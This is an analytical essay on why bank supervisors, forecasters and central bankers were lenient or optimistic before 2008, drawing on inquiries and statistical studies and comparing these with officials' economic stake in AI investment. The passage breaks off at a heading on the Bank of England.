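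The Commission of Investigation found no clear, documented reason why so many watchdogs had been passive at once. It suggested groupthink, but admitted that this explanation was partly hypothetical. Most of the people it interviewed said that until at least the end of 2007 they had seen no major problem except a shortage of cash. People who fail to prevent a disaster have an obvious reason to say nobody saw it coming, but some bankers had lost a lot of their own money, which makes their surprise more believable. A minority said they might have lost their jobs or reputations if they had kept disagreeing, and that kind of fear can make an opinion look more widely shared than it is.

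In 1998 the governor wrote to banks warning them against lending the full price of a house, and in 2000 he wrote that rapid lending could damage the economy and the banks themselves. The letters stopped after November 2002, before the most dangerous years of the boom. This would fit with growing dependence making officials more timid. But the new regulator took over bank supervision in 2003, so the central bank may have thought that writing such letters was no longer its job.

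Foreign assessments suggest that dependence on property taxes does not fully explain Irish officials' optimism. An IMF team that visited Dublin in March 2006 thought the outlook for the financial system was positive, and the OECD expected a soft landing. Neither organization relied on Irish property taxes. Their conclusions also reassured any Irish officials who had doubts.

### Light supervision in Britain

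In the mid-2000s, Britain relied on financial companies for about a quarter of its corporation tax, and ministers wanted London to keep attracting business from other financial centers. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised the banks, including the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which later needed a £45.5 billion rescue.

The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) is the regulator's account of its own failure, and two independent advisers reviewed it. It puts most of the blame on RBS's managers and board, but also faults the FSA for paying too much attention to how banks treated customers and too little to whether they could survive. According to the BBC's *Abdication at the Royal Bank*, the FSA concluded in 2003 that its rules on banks' access to cash weren't good enough, but in 2004 it chose not to prioritise changing them. Access to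 cash was especially important for RBS because it relied heavily on short-term borrowing.

The FSA said it had been under political pressure. *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP* quotes Ed Balls, who promised in his first speech as minister for the City of London to protect a "light touch, risk-based regulatory regime". Hoban, a Conservative minister, used the report to attack his Labour predecessors, but the Conservatives had also wanted lighter regulation. A policy group they set up proposed removing rules on mortgage lending in August 2007, a month before the run on the British lender Northern Rock.

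Documents from before a regulator's failure are more useful than its later explanation, because a regulator that has failed has a reason to blame politicians. In 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair complained in a speech that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was inhibiting respectable businesses. The FSA's chairman wrote to him in protest, arguing in part that the agency used far fewer people to supervise a large bank than American regulators did. The letter shows that the political pressure was real and that the chairman was proud of the FSA's light supervision.

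It doesn't show that he privately disagreed with Blair. In 2011 the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, said that its approach had reflected "widely held, but mistaken assumptions about the stability of financial systems" as well as political pressure, according to Financial Planning Today's *FSA admits it failed in supervision of RBS*. If supervisors already believed that markets were stable, politicians didn't need to put much pressure on them.

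### American supervisors and their fees

In the United States, investigators found that a bank supervisor depended financially on a bank it oversaw. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual was the largest of them. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that Washington Mutual paid 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. A bank could also change regulators by changing the type of license it held. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007.

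Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but the agency didn't force the bank to fix them. The agency's director, John Reich, called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email. Another official wrote that it was hard to justify more than constant nagging while the bank wasn't suffering losses.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had a different stake in Washington Mutual, because it insures deposits and would have had to pay if the bank failed. In 2008 the FDIC wanted to give the bank a worse safety rating. Reich's agency resisted until about a week before the bank failed that September, in the largest bank failure in American history. The two agencies also had different duties and habits, so the fees may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, this is the inquiries' best evidence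 that an official body's own stake affected its judgment, although that stake was in its budget rather than in the national economy.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, examined the whole financial system and interviewed more than 700 witnesses. In *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), the majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable. They blamed regulators' faith in self-correcting markets and the Federal Reserve's failure to use its power to set standards for mortgage lending. They also described the financial industry as very influential. It earned 27% of American corporate profits in 2006, up from 15% in 1980, and spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008.

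The commission split six to four, with all four Republican appointees dissenting. Three of them argued jointly that large banks had also failed in European countries with different regulators and rules, so American deregulation and lobbying couldn't be the main cause. This is a fair objection to explanations based on Washington politics, but it weakens the idea of economic dependence less, because several of those countries also relied heavily on banking or property.

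### The IMF and its largest members

The IMF reviews the economies of the member countries that own and fund it. As late as the summer of 2008, its management was confident that the United States had "avoided a hard landing", according to Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011). VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* notes that the IMF's views on the American economy were much the same as the Federal Reserve's, even after house prices began to fall.

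The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) attributes the IMF's failure to several causes, mainly groupthink among economists who had similar training and thought a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely. The evaluators also found that staff felt unable to criticize the largest members freely and sometimes censored themselves without being pressured. In their official response, IMF staff (2011) said the challenge was to discuss vulnerabilities frankly, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public". The IMF's public reports may therefore be a poor guide to what its staff think.

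Ireland has less than 1% of the votes at the IMF, so the staff had little to fear from offending it. The IMF still gave Irish banks a glowing review in 2006. Deference to powerful members might explain the IMF's mildness toward the United States, but its mistake about Ireland looks more like an analytical error.

### Shared models at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's interest rate committee publishes full transcripts of its meetings after about five years. The sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Brundage and Michael Schultz studied these transcripts for *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), both by reading the discussions closely and by using software that groups words into recurring topics.

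"Seeing Like the Fed", a 2017 paper, concluded that the Federal Open Market Committee failed to see the crisis coming because of the theory its members used to understand the economy. The standard macroeconomics of the time covered growth, employment, inflation and interest rates, but little of the inner workings of finance. Members knew that house prices were falling and that some borrowers couldn't repay their loans, but they treated these as separate, limited problems and tended to interpret bad news hopefully. They didn't see that unpaid mortgages would ruin complex securities, and that losses on those securities would threaten the banks that had borrowed to buy them.

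The committee's decisions support the view that its members were sincere. Its chair, Ben Bernanke, told Congress in March 2007 that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. On September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee left interest rates unchanged. Members hiding their alarm would probably have voted for a cut, which they could have explained as a precaution.

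The transcripts are limited as evidence because members knew the public would eventually read them, and may have been more guarded than they were in private conversations. The study also can't show why the committee kept a model that left so much out. People can keep using a theory because it usually works or because they like its conclusions. A group that shares a motivated belief would sound optimistic in private as well as in public.

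But the Federal Reserve's failure is hard to attribute to economic dependence alone. Its governors have 14-year terms and never face voters, and many academic economists with no responsibility for the economy used the same models and made the same mistake. So even officials with little personally at stake could badly misjudge the danger. In Ireland, a faulty model and a fear of upsetting the market both contributed, because cautious managers could use the model as a respectable reason to leave out alarming numbers.

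### The people who warned

Officials did hear warnings. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that bankers and fund managers earned bonuses for beating their rivals, which they could do by taking risks that paid off in most years but caused enormous losses in a few. Banks kept some of these risks themselves, he said, so if the losses came, they might stop trusting each other and refuse to lend. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise largely misguided. Rajan's career didn't suffer, and he later ran India's central bank. But the IMF's evaluators found that his warning had little influence on the IMF's own work.

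Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, showed in 2002 that banking crises tended to follow periods when both credit and asset prices had risen unusually far above their trends. Borio and his colleague William White presented a similar argument at the central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole in 2003. Most central bankers continued to think that they couldn't reliably identify bubbles and should limit the damage after they burst. After the crisis, international regulators adopted a version of Borio and Lowe's credit measure as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital.

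The Basel economists' method seems to have mattered more than their position. They had no national economy to protect, which may have made it easier for them to be frank, but the IMF staff who praised Ireland's banks had none to protect either. Central bankers could have used the same method, so the standard models don't fully excuse them.

In 2007 Morgan Kelly compared Ireland with earlier housing booms in other rich countries and warned that Irish house prices could fall by about half after inflation. Ireland's central bank replied in print that the pattern was much weaker before adjusting for inflation. This was true but gave little reassurance, because the same real loss requires a larger fall in selling prices when inflation is low. If inflation is 10% a year and a house sells for the same amount after four years, it has lost about 32% of its real value, but its owner can still sell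 it for enough to repay the mortgage. With the 2% inflation typical of the euro area, the same real loss means a 26% fall in the selling price, which could leave many recent buyers owing more than their homes are worth.

The finance minister's advisers also prepared notes for him that attributed Irish house prices to population growth and other economic fundamentals. Prices later fell by roughly half. Honohan and colleagues acknowledge that Kelly's evidence on Ireland was thin, and they fault the central bank for failing to rethink its message after his warning rather than for failing to believe him.

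### What disasters alone can't show

Governments order inquiries after disasters, so these cases can't show how often economic dependence leads to lenient supervision. Suppose eight of ten countries that had banking crises had depended heavily on banking or property. If 32 of 40 countries without a crisis had depended on them just as heavily, the share would be 80% in both groups, and heavily dependent countries would have been no more likely than the others to have a crisis.

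Some governments did act during a boom. When Irish supervisors debated requiring extra capital for large mortgages, they noted in their papers that Australia and Canada already had stricter requirements. Both countries had large banks and rising house prices, and neither had a major bank fail in 2008. An Irish inquiry had no reason to ask why Australian officials had been firmer, but the answer would help show whether economic dependence or something else explains the difference.

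Hindsight also makes optimism look less reasonable than it was. In 2007 the IMF's staff told Ireland that sharp rises in house prices had led to sharp falls about 40% of the time. An official who said a soft landing was the most likely outcome therefore had the odds slightly in his favor. His mistake was to prepare so little for a sharp fall. By the same standard, an official today could reasonably think an AI disaster is unlikely and still be too optimistic if he fails to prepare for one.

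### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The comparison with officials before 2008 works best for financial risk. AI companies and their suppliers now owe large debts to banks, insurers and private funds, and officials who describe those debts have the same fear of causing a panic. A warning about a weak bank can start a run on it, so staying silent in public can be the responsible choice.

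A minister who warns that an AI model might help someone attack a power grid doesn't make the model more dangerous, although he may lower its maker's share price. He might have a good reason to keep the technical details secret, but he can't claim, as some bank supervisors could, that the warning itself would cause the disaster. If officials stay quiet about safety, protecting investment is therefore a more likely motive than it was for those supervisors.

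When house prices fell, the losses also exposed the mistakes of 2008, even to people who had trusted the banks. AI shares could fall because customers won't pay enough, which would not show whether the systems are safe. High profits wouldn't show this either, since a profitable AI company can have a very unsafe model. American supervisors found it hard to do more than nag Washington Mutual while it was making money, but the bank's profits were at least connected to the danger.

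Several of the Irish regulator's problems could easily recur with AI. It had to promote the industry it supervised, it worried about losing business to foreign competitors, and it relied on the banks' own stress tests. One bank had tested for the effect of Ireland's smoking ban on pubs but not for a severe recession. Officials who accept an AI company's safety tests without checking them could also miss a serious risk that the company didn't test for.

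Before 2008, most bankers told officials that their banks were safe, but the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could cause catastrophic harm. An official who adopted the AI industry's views would therefore hear both reassurance and alarm. AI risk also has no standard theory comparable to the macroeconomics that the Federal Reserve's committee shared. Officials can therefore choose which experts to believe, which could give their economic interests more influence.

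## Statistical studies of officials with an economic stake

Unlike inquiries, statistical studies compare hundreds or thousands of decisions, including many that turned out well, to check whether officials with more to lose were more lenient. Bank supervision suits this kind of study because supervisors grade every bank on the same scale and bank failures eventually become public.

### Two supervisors for one bank

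American banks can choose their supervisor, so simple comparisons of supervisors' grades are misleading. If reckless banks tend to choose a lenient supervisor, that supervisor will give many bad grades and look strict.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a rotation of bank examiners that became widespread after a 1994 law. State supervisors and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, took turns examining state-licensed banks, switching every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. A bank couldn't choose its next examiner, and the schedule didn't depend on the bank's health. If grades regularly got worse when federal examiners arrived and better when state examiners did, changes in the banks' health would be an unlikely explanation, because they would have to follow the same schedule.

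The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners gave each bank a grade from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to markets. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse, and state examiners made the rest. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for management, the part of the grade that depends most on an examiner's judgment.

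Most examinations didn't change a bank's grade. At a bank's first federal examination in the data, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks. At the state examination that followed, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5 per 100.

Agarwal and colleagues looked at what later happened to the banks, because a difference in grades doesn't show which supervisor was right. When federal examiners had been unusually harsh on a bank compared with state examiners, the bank was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later. This is partly circular, because a problem bank is one with a grade of 4 or 5, and harsh examiners give more of those. Bank failures are better evidence, and states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones also had more failures. Lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners, so their strictness doesn't seem to have left businesses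 short of credit, at least in the short run.

### Local jobs and private careers

State supervisors were most lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate (a typical-sized change in the data) widened the gap in grades by about 50%. A one-standard-deviation fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. Agarwal and colleagues infer that state supervisors were trying to protect local jobs and lending, which a bank closure or a takeover by an out-of-state bank could reduce. Unemployment mattered more than any other factor they tested.

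Of all the studies of supervisors, this one comes closest to testing whether economic dependence makes officials lenient. But the rotation determined only who examined a bank, not where unemployment rose. Even if state examiners didn't become more lenient in a slump, the gap could have widened because federal examiners became harsher, or because examiners have more to disagree about when borrowers are struggling. The result is consistent with a concern for local jobs but doesn't prove that this concern influenced state examiners.

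Agarwal and colleagues used online résumés to estimate how many of each state's examiners later took jobs in finance. If examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired, the lenient states should have had more of these moves, but they had fewer. The study's explanation is that lenient states had less able examiners, whom banks didn't want. This result doesn't rule out a modest career motive, because a larger effect of ability could hide it. In a January 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that capture by the industry explained some of the differences between states. By 2013 they had found no support for corruption as an explanation, and measures of corruption in state government didn't predict leniency either.

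Leniency could also come from inexperience. States that spent more of their supervision budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years of experience, graded more like the federal agencies. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

State supervisors were also about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, toward a bank one standard deviation larger than average. Larger banks pay state supervisors higher fees, and the Office of Thrift Supervision similarly relied on fees from Washington Mutual. But larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, and the study can't separate these explanations.

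The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state supervisors' professional association, criticized the 2012 draft, arguing that state and federal examiners consult each other so closely that a grade seldom belongs to one side (CSBS 2012). But close consultation should have brought their grades closer together, so it can't easily explain why they differed. A better objection was that a harsher grade isn't necessarily more accurate, since local supervisors may know things that visiting examiners miss. The failure rates only partly answer this objection because, as Agarwal and colleagues concede, an economy in which no bank ever got into trouble would probably be taking too little risk.

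Economists still use the design. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) applies the same rotation to the start of the 2008 crisis, on the reasoning that banks whose troubles came to light early received more scrutiny later.

### Bank closures around elections

Another approach is to compare the same government at different times. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its license before an election than after one, even allowing for the state of the economy and the bank's finances.

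This timing is hard to explain as a sincere mistake, because a minister who thinks a bank is healthy has no reason to change his mind just after an election. But it is clearer evidence of fear of voters than of economic dependence, since closing a bank can anger depositors even if the banking industry is a small part of the economy. To connect the delay to dependence, researchers would need to show that it was longest for the banks whose failure would do the most economic damage.

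The countries in the study were also very different from the United States or Britain. However, *The politics of bank failures in Russia*, by Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, cites research that found similar delays in the United States, a richer country.

### Steel plants that were major employers

Pollution enforcement is a closer parallel to AI safety, because pollution regulators are supposed to protect the public from harm rather than keep companies solvent. *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry* (Deily and Gray, 1989) examined air-pollution enforcement at 49 American steel plants between 1977 and 1986. The industry was shrinking fast, and 21 of the plants had closed or lost most of their capacity by 1987.

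Deily and Gray first estimated how likely each plant was to close, using features such as its age, size and location. They then counted the inspections, penalties and other actions that state and federal regulators directed at each plant.

| Difference between two otherwise similar plants | Difference in enforcement actions |
|---|---|
| Chance of closing is 10 percentage points higher | 5% fewer |
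| Workforce is 10% larger relative to local employment | 2.2% fewer |
| Emissions are 10% higher | 2.1% more |

The last two effects almost cancel out. A plant that emitted 10% more pollution than its neighbor and was also a 10% larger local employer would probably face about the same amount of enforcement.

Contrary to Deily and Gray's expectations, plants in counties with high unemployment received more enforcement on average. Regulators in those counties still eased off the plants most at risk of closing. A higher risk of closing reduced enforcement only where unemployment exceeded 7.2%. To explain the higher average, Deily and Gray suggest that areas with high unemployment may also have been more polluted or crowded, which would have made cleaner air more valuable there.

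This study is weaker evidence than the bank study because it covers only 49 plants and has no rotation. Regulators may also have spared plants that were about to shut because demanding millions of dollars of equipment from them seemed pointless. But that can't easily explain why large local employers got gentler treatment.

The regulators' worry about jobs was reasonable, because plants that could expect more enforcement were more likely to close. Deily and Gray assume that regulators weighed cleaner air against hardship in the town, and nothing in their data suggests that regulators underestimated the harm from pollution. The study is good evidence that an economic stake changes officials' decisions, but not that it makes them optimistic. A minister who relaxes an AI rule to save a data center could be making the same kind of trade-off.

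### Forecasts during a boom

Forecasts reflect beliefs more closely than enforcement decisions do, and researchers can check them against outcomes. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, checked official forecasts for 33 countries, 26 of them European. The growth forecasts were too high on average, and the error was larger during economic booms. Honest errors should average out near zero over a long enough period.

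| Forecast horizon | Average excess in forecast growth | Extra excess for each 1% that GDP was above its trend |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.4 points | 0.20 points |
| Two years | 1.1 points | 0.50 points |
| Three years | 1.8 points | 0.67 points |

Frankel thinks the bias is larger in longer-range forecasts because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Officials tended to treat booms as permanent, and in slumps they expected the economy to recover too quickly.

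An optimistic forecast can let a government that depends on AI investment avoid painful choices. In 2001 the White House expected budget surpluses of about $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it win support for tax cuts and new spending. The forecast soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

The averages have another possible explanation besides wishful thinking. For many of the European countries, the three-year forecasts cover only 2001 to 2009, so the data end in a severe recession that most private forecasters also missed. A fairer test compares officials with private forecasters over the same period. Frankel cites one such study from Japan, in which official forecasts made 16 months ahead were too high by 0.7 percentage points and significantly less accurate than private ones.

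The euro countries provide better evidence of a motive. They had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, and their forecasts were especially optimistic in booms. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up study, most of them predicted every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall below 3%, even when they were above it. Honest errors would be unlikely to put the forecasts under the legal limit so consistently.

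Chile's economy and government revenue depended heavily on copper, which gave its officials reason to be optimistic. Yet their year-ahead forecasts underestimated growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Frankel credits rules that Chile introduced in 2000 to protect its forecasters from political pressure. American budget officials also underestimated tax revenue from 1993 to 1999, during much of the dotcom boom. An economy can depend heavily on one industry without its official forecasts becoming too optimistic, and who makes the forecasts seems to matter a great deal.

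### How the Federal Reserve responds to falling shares

Central bankers are a difficult case for the claim that dependence on high share prices distorts officials' judgment. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) found that between 1994 and 2008, a 10% fall in share prices between two Federal Reserve meetings predicted an interest rate cut of 0.32 percentage points at the next meeting and 1.27 points within a year. Rising share prices didn't predict rate increases of a similar size. Investors call this pattern the "Fed put", after a contract that protects its owner against a falling price.

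Falling shares and rate cuts could both be responses to the same bad economic news. To find out whether the Federal Reserve was paying attention to shares themselves, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen went through the minutes of 184 meetings held from 1994 to 2016 and found 975 mentions of the stock market. Speakers treated share prices as something that affects the economy in 38% of these mentions, most often through the wealth effect, and as a useful predictor of the economy's direction in only 8%. A fall in AI shares would therefore probably get the Federal Reserve's attention for the same reason that Bivens considers it a threat to growth.

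But paying attention to the stock market didn't lead to obvious misjudgment. After a 10% fall in share prices, the Federal Reserve's staff lowered their growth forecast for the next four quarters by a total of about 0.96 percentage points. Private forecasters lowered theirs by 0.88 points, and growth turned out about 0.97 points lower. This suggests that officials responsible for the economy can judge what a falling market means for growth about as well as private forecasters can.

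The Federal Reserve's treatment of longer-term risks is less reassuring. Its policymakers knew that investors might take more risks if they expected a rescue, but Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found little sign that this worry changed their decisions. In meeting transcripts, policymakers were also sometimes reluctant to admit, even in private, that share prices were influencing policy.

The Fed put, the expectation that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates after a market crash, also reduces officials' exposure to a slump in AI. With those cuts, a pause in AI development would do less damage to the economy, and a president would have less reason to fear one. But inflation might limit the cuts, and they wouldn't restore the savings of people who had already sold their stocks.

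### Telling sincere error from concealment

None of these studies measures what officials believed. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014), which Bénabou cites, came closer to measuring beliefs, but its subjects were midlevel managers in mortgage securities, not officials. It covers their home purchases and sales from 2004 to 2006.

A manager who secretly expected a housing crash could still praise the market at work, since his bonus depended on it. But he would have had good reason to sell his own home, rent for a while, or at least put off buying a bigger house. If managers were hiding what they knew, they should have done better with their own homes than similar people outside the business. On average, they did no better, and they neither sold before the crash nor showed unusual caution, so most of them were probably sincere.

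An average can hide a few people who did know, and senior executives may have seen warnings that their midlevel colleagues didn't. A worried manager might also have kept his home because his children went to a local school. The bigger limitation is that the test detects only concealment. Someone who has talked himself into believing in a boom will buy a house just as readily as someone who has made an honest mistake. In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers. This suggests that an informed outsider could have been more cautious. That is consistent with motivated belief among the managers, but they could also have trusted a bad model.

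Distinguishing all three explanations takes several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Honest mistake | Motivated belief | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own money | At risk | At risk | Out of danger |
| Errors over many forecasts | Too high and too low | Mostly too optimistic | Mostly too optimistic, but only in public |
| Timing of bad news | Comes out when officials learn of it | Comes out late, once it is hard to ignore | Comes out after an election or a change of job |
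| Private papers | Match the speeches | Match the speeches | Gloomier than the speeches |

By these standards, the delays in bank closures that Brown and Dinç studied look deliberate. The euro countries' forecasts could reflect either motivated belief or concealment, because Frankel compared only published numbers with outcomes. The state bank examiners are even harder to classify. They may have thought that a struggling bank deserved a better grade, or they may have known it didn't and wanted to give it time.

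Researchers could use the same test on officials who praise AI investments. A senator who called AI shares sound while selling his own would look insincere. Researchers would have to exclude officials who must sell shares under conflict-of-interest rules, since those sales are not evidence of what the officials believe.

Officials' personal investments are a poor test of whether they believe warnings about AI safety. Someone who expects house prices to crash can sell his house, but there is nowhere safe to move money if an AI system escapes human control. AI shares might even do very well until the accident, so an official who fully believes the warnings could sensibly hold them.

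### What carries over to AI safety

The bank and steel studies support the idea that officials become more lenient when strictness threatens local jobs, but the effects they found are moderate. Federal bank examiners made three downgrades for every two that state examiners made, and steel regulators reduced enforcement at large employers without abandoning it. If officials treat AI companies the same way, enforcement is likely to be somewhat weaker but not absent.

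Both studies also used federal examiners' grades as a standard, because federal examiners had less reason than state examiners to worry about jobs in one state. A similar standard is hard to find for AI, since the national government may itself have an economic stake. Foreign governments could supply a comparison, but they have their own reasons to be harsh or lenient toward American companies, such as wanting to protect a domestic competitor or attract a data center.

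A more serious problem is the lack of outcomes to check estimates against. Agarwal and colleagues could compare grades with bank failures, and Frankel could compare forecasts with growth, but nobody can yet do this for an official's estimate of catastrophic AI risk. Suppose one official thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.1%. The first estimate implies about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second about 99%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the second estimate.

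More frequent, less serious harms would provide better data. Officials could predict how many AI-assisted break-ins or serious failures by AI agents will occur in the next year, and researchers could score the predictions as Frankel scored growth forecasts. An official whose predictions were consistently too low would have a measurable bias. That record might still be weak evidence about rare disasters, which could have different causes.

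Legislators' votes on AI bills offer another possible test, since some districts have far more AI investment than others. Simply comparing legislators across districts would be misleading, because companies prefer to build where politicians already welcome them. A better study would follow the same legislators before and after a company announces a data center in their district, and compare them with legislators whose districts narrowly lost the project. Researchers would also have to separate votes on safety from votes on tax breaks or power lines, which a legislator might support just to help the local project. Even then, the votes would only show what legislators were willing to do, which might not match how dangerous they thought AI was.

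A government that wanted stronger evidence could copy the bank rotation by having two agencies take turns testing new versions of the same company's models, on a schedule that neither the company nor the agencies controlled. If one agency was responsible for attracting AI investment and regularly gave better grades, that responsibility would be a plausible reason, though a difference in the testers' skill could also explain the gap. The bank study suggests checking the testers' training and experience before accusing them of protecting the industry.

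## What officials have said about AI and the economy

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of how officials think about AI, but they are easy to misread. Officials are expected to reassure in some jobs and to warn in others, so the meaning of a statement depends partly on the post the speaker held at the time. It also depends on which danger the speaker meant, because someone who talks openly about a market crash may say little about losing control of AI.

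### Growth as a reason to keep going

On November 24, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable. He cited a newspaper figure for AI's share of economic growth that would be much smaller if imports were subtracted. Some readers thought he was preparing to justify a bailout. He replied the next day that he opposed one and didn't think the industry needed it.

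Sacks warned about recession without playing down the financial risk, and concluded that the investment had to continue. A central banker who feared a bubble could have written the same warning, but would probably have concluded that lenders should prepare for losses.

In November Sacks was talking about a fall in investment from any cause. Toward the end of his time in the post, which he left in March 2026, he told technology executives and lawmakers that he opposed efforts to slow AI because of "all the damage that would do to our economic growth", as Bove recounts. On May 3, after leaving, he compared stopping AI progress to halting the economy. He also offered political advice, writing, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." He evidently thought that politicians' fear of a slump would outweigh their voters' dislike of AI, but his statement doesn't show that it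 does.

### Reassurance while technology shares fell

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke at an investor conference in New York on October 21, 2026, during a worldwide fall in technology shares. "I don't see a systemic problem," he said, according to Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. He rejected comparisons with the dotcom bubble, saying that the leading AI companies were profitable and that their founders and executives had large personal stakes in them.

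The point about profits is a good one, and the governor of the Bank of England had made a similar point the previous December. But it applies much less to the developers and private funds that hold the riskier debt than to the largest companies. Even the largest companies are not all financially comfortable. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the next day that Meta's shares had plunged after its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, turned negative. A profitable company that builds too fast can run out of free cash flow and have to borrow or use its savings.

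The founders' stakes are weaker evidence. According to *贝森特闭门会向华尔街放话* (龙), a Chinese account of the same event, Bessent said that the smartest people in the world had 99% of their wealth in these companies. That suggests the founders believe in AI, but they could be wrong, just as the mortgage managers who kept their own homes through the housing bubble were wrong about housing.

Bessent's claim was also narrower than it sounds, because AI shares could halve without causing a systemic problem as long as the losses didn't spread through lenders. Even so, he was more optimistic than the Treasury analysts whose draft paper on an AI bubble had reached the press in July, though the analysts may have been wrong.

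The conference was closed to journalists, and tickets started at $7,500. Bessent's predecessor, Janet Yellen, said she had always made sure journalists could attend when she spoke. The Treasury replied that the event had raised more than $1 million for poverty relief and that Bessent had made the same remarks in public before. If he had, the leak revealed nothing about his private opinion. It probably wouldn't have anyway, since a worried Treasury secretary would be unlikely to say so to hundreds of investors who could sell their shares that afternoon.

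On November 22, with technology shares falling again, Bessent warned that the Federal Reserve could damage the economy by continuing to raise interest rates, according to 汇通财经's *随着AI泡沫担忧加剧，美财长警示美联储过度紧缩或重创经济* (2026). The warning is consistent with what he said in October, because high interest rates can slow an economy even if its financial system is sound. But it would also let him blame the Federal Reserve for a slump that began with AI shares.

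### AI as an argument for lower interest rates

Officials have also used optimism about AI to argue about interest rates. Suppose businesses can produce 2% more each year, but customers try to buy 3% more. Prices will tend to rise, and the central bank will want higher interest rates to restrain spending. If AI lets businesses produce 3% more, the pressure on prices disappears, but it returns if building data centers also raises spending growth to 4%. The argument for lower rates therefore depends on whether AI increases output before it increases demand for workers, chips and electricity.

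On October 15, 2025, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called AI a "huge positive supply shock" that would hold prices down, according to Axios' *Trump's economic adviser*. He compared the situation to the 1990s, when Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, let unemployment stay low without raising rates and the country enjoyed "three or four really great boom years". Hassett thought the Federal Reserve had a similar opportunity now. He did not see a high probability of a bubble bursting, "because the productivity gains are so high".

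The boom that Hassett admired ended in the dotcom crash. The internet made businesses more productive, but investors still paid far too much for internet companies. Large productivity gains are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the risk of a bubble.

Hassett's motives are hard to separate. His job made him answerable for growth, but he was also one of five finalists to lead the Federal Reserve, and the president choosing among them wanted lower rates. Still, when asked about a White House colleague's view that the Federal Reserve should cut rates dramatically, he declined to endorse it, though doing so might have helped his chances.

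Before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh had also argued that AI could let the economy grow without more inflation, but he has become more cautious. At the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in October 2026, he called AI a "shock" whose path might be "very bumpy", although he expected it to create wealth eventually, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). In San Francisco on November 16, he said that "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall", causing a slowdown and higher unemployment. Rugaber (2026) notes in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that Warsh spent more time on the downsides of AI than in earlier speeches.

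In San Francisco, Warsh didn't mention inflation, though many of his colleagues blamed data centers for rising prices. New figures had just shown inflation accelerating, and many members of the rate-setting committee had signaled support for further increases. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) had already described Warsh's argument as a long-run bet made while AI was clearly adding to inflation.

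One speech at a conference on productivity is limited evidence, especially as Warsh had promised in October to contain inflation. But he openly discussed a crash, which an official protecting AI investment would have had more reason to avoid. He left out the risk that was most awkward for his own earlier argument, and concern for his reputation explains the omission better than economic dependence does. His optimism also hadn't kept interest rates down, since the committee was debating further increases.

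### A year of warnings from the Bank of England

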